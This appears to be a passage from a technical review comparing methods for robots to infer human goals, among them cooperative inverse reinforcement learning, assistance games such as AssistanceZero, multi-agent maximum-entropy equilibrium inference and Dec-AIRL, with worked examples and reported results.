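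The two players also have to agree on a solution. In the drinks example, it would work equally well if tapping the coffee tin meant tea and fetching the mug meant coffee. If she uses one code and the robot the other, they average 0.1, much less than if she had ignored the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work.

### Working out her reply

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to avoid searching through the decision rules. A candidate plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to each of her actions. Since she knows her reward, the algorithm can work out her best action for each possible reward separately. With 20 rewards and four actions, it compares 80 values instead of a trillion rules.

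Let σ be a plan in which the robot takes action a_r now and follows the plan σ(a_h) after she takes action a_h. If the state s includes her reward weights, the update is

Q(s, a_h, σ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r) V(s′, σ(a_h))

V(s, σ) = r(s) + γ max Q(s, a_h, σ),

where the maximum is over her actions. To allow for mistakes, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over a noisy policy, for example one proportional to exp(βQ). This resembles the choice rule in MaxEnt IRL, but the Q-values now include the robot's reaction.

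With β = 1 and the first code for the drinks, she taps the tin with probability 0.69 if she wants coffee and 0.23 if she wants tea. After a tap, the robot is 75 per cent sure that she wants coffee. A model that leaves out the robot's reaction predicts a tap with probability 0.45 whichever drink she wants, so a tap does not change its estimate of which drink that is.

Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking task, in which a simulated person and a robot add ingredients to a shared meal and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

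Long tasks still take a lot of computation, because each plan must include a response to everything the person might do. If both agents have three actions, there are 81 two-step plans and about 1.6 million three-step plans before the algorithm discards any. Malik and colleagues therefore also adapted approximate methods, which handled a version with about 10 billion states.

### When the robot expects the wrong person

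In another simulation, Malik and colleagues varied both what the person did and what the robot expected her to do. She either planned around the robot's reactions or ignored them, and in each case she acted with or without mistakes. The table shows how often the pair made the right meal when there were four recipes and three ingredients.

| What the person does | Robot expects planning, no mistakes | Robot expects planning, mistakes | Robot expects to be ignored, no mistakes | Robot expects to be ignored, mistakes |
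|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans around robot, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Plans around robot, mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Ignores robot, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Ignores robot, mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour mattered more than the robot's model of it. A robot designed for a person who ignored it and made no mistakes did as well with a helpful person as the robots designed for one. The robot in the last column, whose model is closest to the assumptions of MaxEnt IRL, did best with the person it was designed for and worst with the other three, probably because it treated some of their signals as mistakes. All four robots planned with their full uncertainty about the recipe, so the table compares models of the person, not the whole MaxEnt method.

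The researchers also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. The robot trained on the assistance game succeeded more often with five recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. But the researchers had told everyone which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was only an "observer", which may have affected the ratings.

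### Learning while acting

Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a robot can serve people better by solving an assistance game than by learning a reward first and then acting on it, because the game combines learning with action.

Suppose the person who wants a drink will arrive in five minutes, which is how long the kettle takes to boil. The right drink is worth 1 on time and 0.7 if it is late. A robot that learns her reward before acting waits for her to arrive, then boils the water and earns 0.7. A robot that commits to a drink in advance earns 0.5 on average. An assistant boils the water before she arrives, since she needs it for either drink, and chooses the drink when she shows which one she wants. If her signal is clear, the assistant earns 1.

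A reward learner that replans after each observation can get much of this benefit too. Boiling water is the first step in making either drink, so the learner would start the kettle even if it were planning to make tea, then switch to coffee when she tapped the coffee tin. But like any robot that plans only for its current mean reward, it would never ask her a question, whereas an assistant would do so when the answer was useful enough to justify asking.

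The main objection is that these gains depend on the right prior and the right model of the person. If the robot gives zero probability to her wanting juice, nothing she does will change that. If it misunderstands her signals, it will be confident about the wrong drink. MaxEnt IRL can have missing features and a wrong choice model too, but an assistant also relies on its model of her to decide when to ask, when to wait and how to interpret her silence.

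### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to the house and lose 1 for each wrong one.

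The researchers fixed a model of the person, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They then tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after they adjusted the rewards and added a training signal for correct blocks, the assistant built only 7 per cent of the house.

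AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. In this game, the search requires predictions of what the person will do next and which changes are correct. Both depend on the hidden blueprint, so a neural network predicts her next action and the block that belongs at each location. If a block has a predicted probability of 0.7 of belonging in a certain place, placing it there gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At a probability of 0.4, placing it loses 0.2 on average, so the assistant does better to wait for more evidence.

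The main comparison was with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as autocomplete does. The other, called SFT (supervised fine-tuning), also learned to copy an expert human helper. The simulation results are averages over houses that the assistants had not seen in training. Sixteen people also built houses with some of the assistants and rated how helpful the assistants were out of 5.

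| Helper | Share of house it built in simulation | Simulated person's actions | Rating by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 245 | n/a |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 | n/a |
| SFT | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | n/a | n/a | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-tailed). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed other misplaced blocks itself.

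This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful scale, but the comparison with imitation was uneven. The SFT assistant was trained on only nine recorded sessions of an expert helping, while AssistanceZero trained on about eight million simulated steps. The study also didn't test MaxEnt IRL or any other method that learns a reward and then plans with it.

The choice of human model greatly affected how well the assistant performed. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight models and tested it with all the others. The worst assistants came from the two models that treat people as nearly optimal. One of these approximates the noisy choice rule behind MaxEnt IRL, and it predicted real people's actions very badly, with a cross-entropy of 12.2. If this figure uses natural logarithms, guessing uniformly among the game's 20,000 actions would have given a better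 score of 9.9. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions.

This result doesn't rule out a better version of the MaxEnt model. The researchers gave theirs a small, fixed amount of randomness, and it finished 99 per cent of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80 per cent. Fitting β to the recordings instead might have helped.

Even the chosen model includes only part of a person's adaptation. The simulated person responds to what the assistant has built, and some of the model's data came from people working with a helper. But the simulated person plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never deliberately teaches the assistant or leaves work for it to finish.

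### Learning a code by playing

All these solutions require a model of the person in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the person and the assistant learn to coordinate over many rounds. In each round, the person sees what she currently wants and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and then both see the reward.

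The number of possible policy pairs grows exponentially here too. With ten possible wishes and five actions for each agent, there are about 30 billion pairs. The paper's algorithms run in polynomial time, and their average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best fixed pair's average. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

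The guarantee can be weak. In the drinks example, the guaranteed value is 63 per cent of 1.1, or just under 0.70, which is no better than the two would get by ignoring each other. The algorithms may do better than this. Progress can also be slow, because halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two start with a shared code that links her actions to the assistant's policies.

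The proof also requires the person to follow a particular algorithm, which changes her policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. Her wishes can vary from round to round, but the assistant must not influence them. The assistant also has to see the reward after each round, which a learner that relies on demonstrations can't do.

### Inferring rewards from a game

The other approach infers what each agent wanted from a record of their interactions. Suppose pairs of similar drivers meet at a narrow bridge. A driver gains 1 by going while the other waits, gains 0 by waiting, and loses an unknown amount d if both go. Each driver goes 40 per cent of the time, and the task is to infer d from that frequency.

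Explaining one driver's choices requires knowing what she expected the other driver to do, which leads to the same regress as with the clothes hanger. The usual solution is to assume an *equilibrium*, in which each driver's policy is a noisy best response to the other's actual policy. If each knows that the other goes 40 per cent of the time, going is worth 0.6 − 0.4d on average. With β = 1, this must equal ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, so d ≈ 2.5.

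If people don't play the equilibrium, the estimate of d can be badly wrong. Suppose each driver believes that the other goes 80 per cent of the time. Their choices then imply that 0.2 − 0.8d = −0.41, so d is about 0.76. If they believe it is 20 per cent, d is about 6.0. The choices are the same in both cases and at equilibrium, so more recordings of the same behaviour won't show which belief the drivers hold.

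MaxEnt IRL with causal entropy gives the same answer of 2.5 if the modeller treats the other driver as part of the environment and uses his observed policy. It therefore makes the same assumption about her beliefs. The game has an advantage when conditions change, for example if crossing first becomes worth 2 instead of 1. A learner that still assumes the other driver goes 40 per cent of the time predicts that she will go 55 per cent of the time. In the new equilibrium, each driver goes only 47 per cent of the time, because each expects the other to go more often.

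Mehr and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to continuous movement in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*. They call their version of a noisy equilibrium an entropic cost equilibrium. Their algorithm computes it exactly when the agents' motion is linear and their costs are quadratic, and otherwise improves an approximation step by step. In simulated collision avoidance and on recordings of real traffic, their method inferred costs more accurately than a standard method that doesn't model the agents' interaction as a game.

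A game can also have several equilibria. If the drivers at the bridge have β = 3 and d is still 2.5, both go about 35 per cent of the time in one equilibrium. In others, one driver goes 95 per cent of the time and the other almost never does. Suppose local custom favours northbound drivers at half of the bridges and southbound drivers at the rest. In the pooled data, each side goes about 48 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes both sides behave alike would infer from this that d is about 1.2, less than half the true value.

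Researchers often don't test the assumption that demonstrations come from an equilibrium. Alkır and colleagues also make this assumption. In their simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators', but the demonstrations fitted the assumption.

### Sorting onions beside a person

Equilibrium models often assume that each agent can see the whole state, which is unrealistic when people and robots work together. Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, give the example of two people sorting onions on a conveyor. A robot that replaces one of them can see the onions but can't see whether the other person has already judged one to be bad, so both may reach for the same onion.

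Dec-AIRL learns from recordings of a skilled team whose members share a reward. It is a version of adversarial IRL and repeats three steps:

1. It simulates a team using its current policies.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the simulated behaviour from the recordings, and raises the reward for behaviour that looks more like the recordings.
3. It improves both policies for the new reward. A single network that sees the full state judges how well the team is doing, but each team member acts only on what it can see.

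The robot then takes over one member's policy and works with a person in place of the other.

Suresh and colleagues compared Dec-AIRL with two older methods that assume everyone can see the full state. In a simulation, a robot arm fed a patient who moved towards the spoon, and the robot couldn't see the patient's pose perfectly. The older methods brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but missed and dropped some food. Dec-AIRL took a slightly longer path than the demonstrator and fed the patient correctly. For onion sorting, the researchers recorded pairs of people with cameras and used the learned policy on a physical robot. Dec-AIRL was much better than the older methods at avoiding clashes with the person.

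These results show the benefit of modelling what each agent can see, but the study didn't include plain MaxEnt IRL. No robot took part in the recordings, so they can't show how people will change when they work with this one. The robot has one fixed policy, learned alongside a simulated partner, and doesn't infer what a new partner wants. If that partner sorts in a different order from the recorded teams, Dec-AIRL has no step to correct for it.

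### Comparing the costs

| Method | What it needs | Main computation | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL with causal entropy | Features, transition model and the partner's policy | One planning problem for each update of the weights | She signals to the robot or misjudges its policy |
| Exact assistance game | Every possible reward with its probability, and her choice rule | Number of plans explodes with the length of the task | Her reward is not on the list, or she uses another code |
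| AssistanceZero | Example goals and recordings of people | Millions of simulated steps, with a search at each one | Real people differ from the human model |
| Maximum entropy game | Each agent's features and a model of how they move | All agents' policies together, for each update | People misjudge one another, or there are several equilibria |
| Dec-AIRL | Many recordings of skilled teams | Repeated training of the whole team | A new partner works differently |

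Most of the computation and data collection happens before the robot is used. AssistanceZero ran 100 simulated searches for each of its eight million training steps, but once trained it did just as well without searching. Dec-AIRL needed about 100,000 recorded steps for the feeding task, although a trained program supplied them. That much preparation may be worthwhile for a factory robot that will do the same job for years, but it isn't for someone who wants to teach a robot a new task in an afternoon.

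There are also intermediate options. Van der Spaa and colleagues' two-level model avoids solving the full game by assuming that the person knows the robot's latest policy. Interactive IRL makes a similar assumption at the start of each episode.

MaxEnt IRL is still a sensible choice when the learner's behaviour can't affect the demonstrations, as with recorded taxi trips. It can also work with a partner present if the partner follows a fixed policy that both the modeller and the person know. A model of the person's reactions also adds little if the robot will later act alone on a task where small errors in the reward don't change the best plan.

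The case for a richer model of the person is strongest when the robot has to act before it knows what she wants and her next move depends on its response. Even then, the modeller needs evidence about how people behave with that robot. In Malik and colleagues' simulation, a robot that expected a noisy person to plan around its responses made the right meal 97 per cent of the time when she did and 41 per cent when she ignored the robot. A few trial sessions with real people would show which case is closer to their behaviour before anyone builds the richer model.
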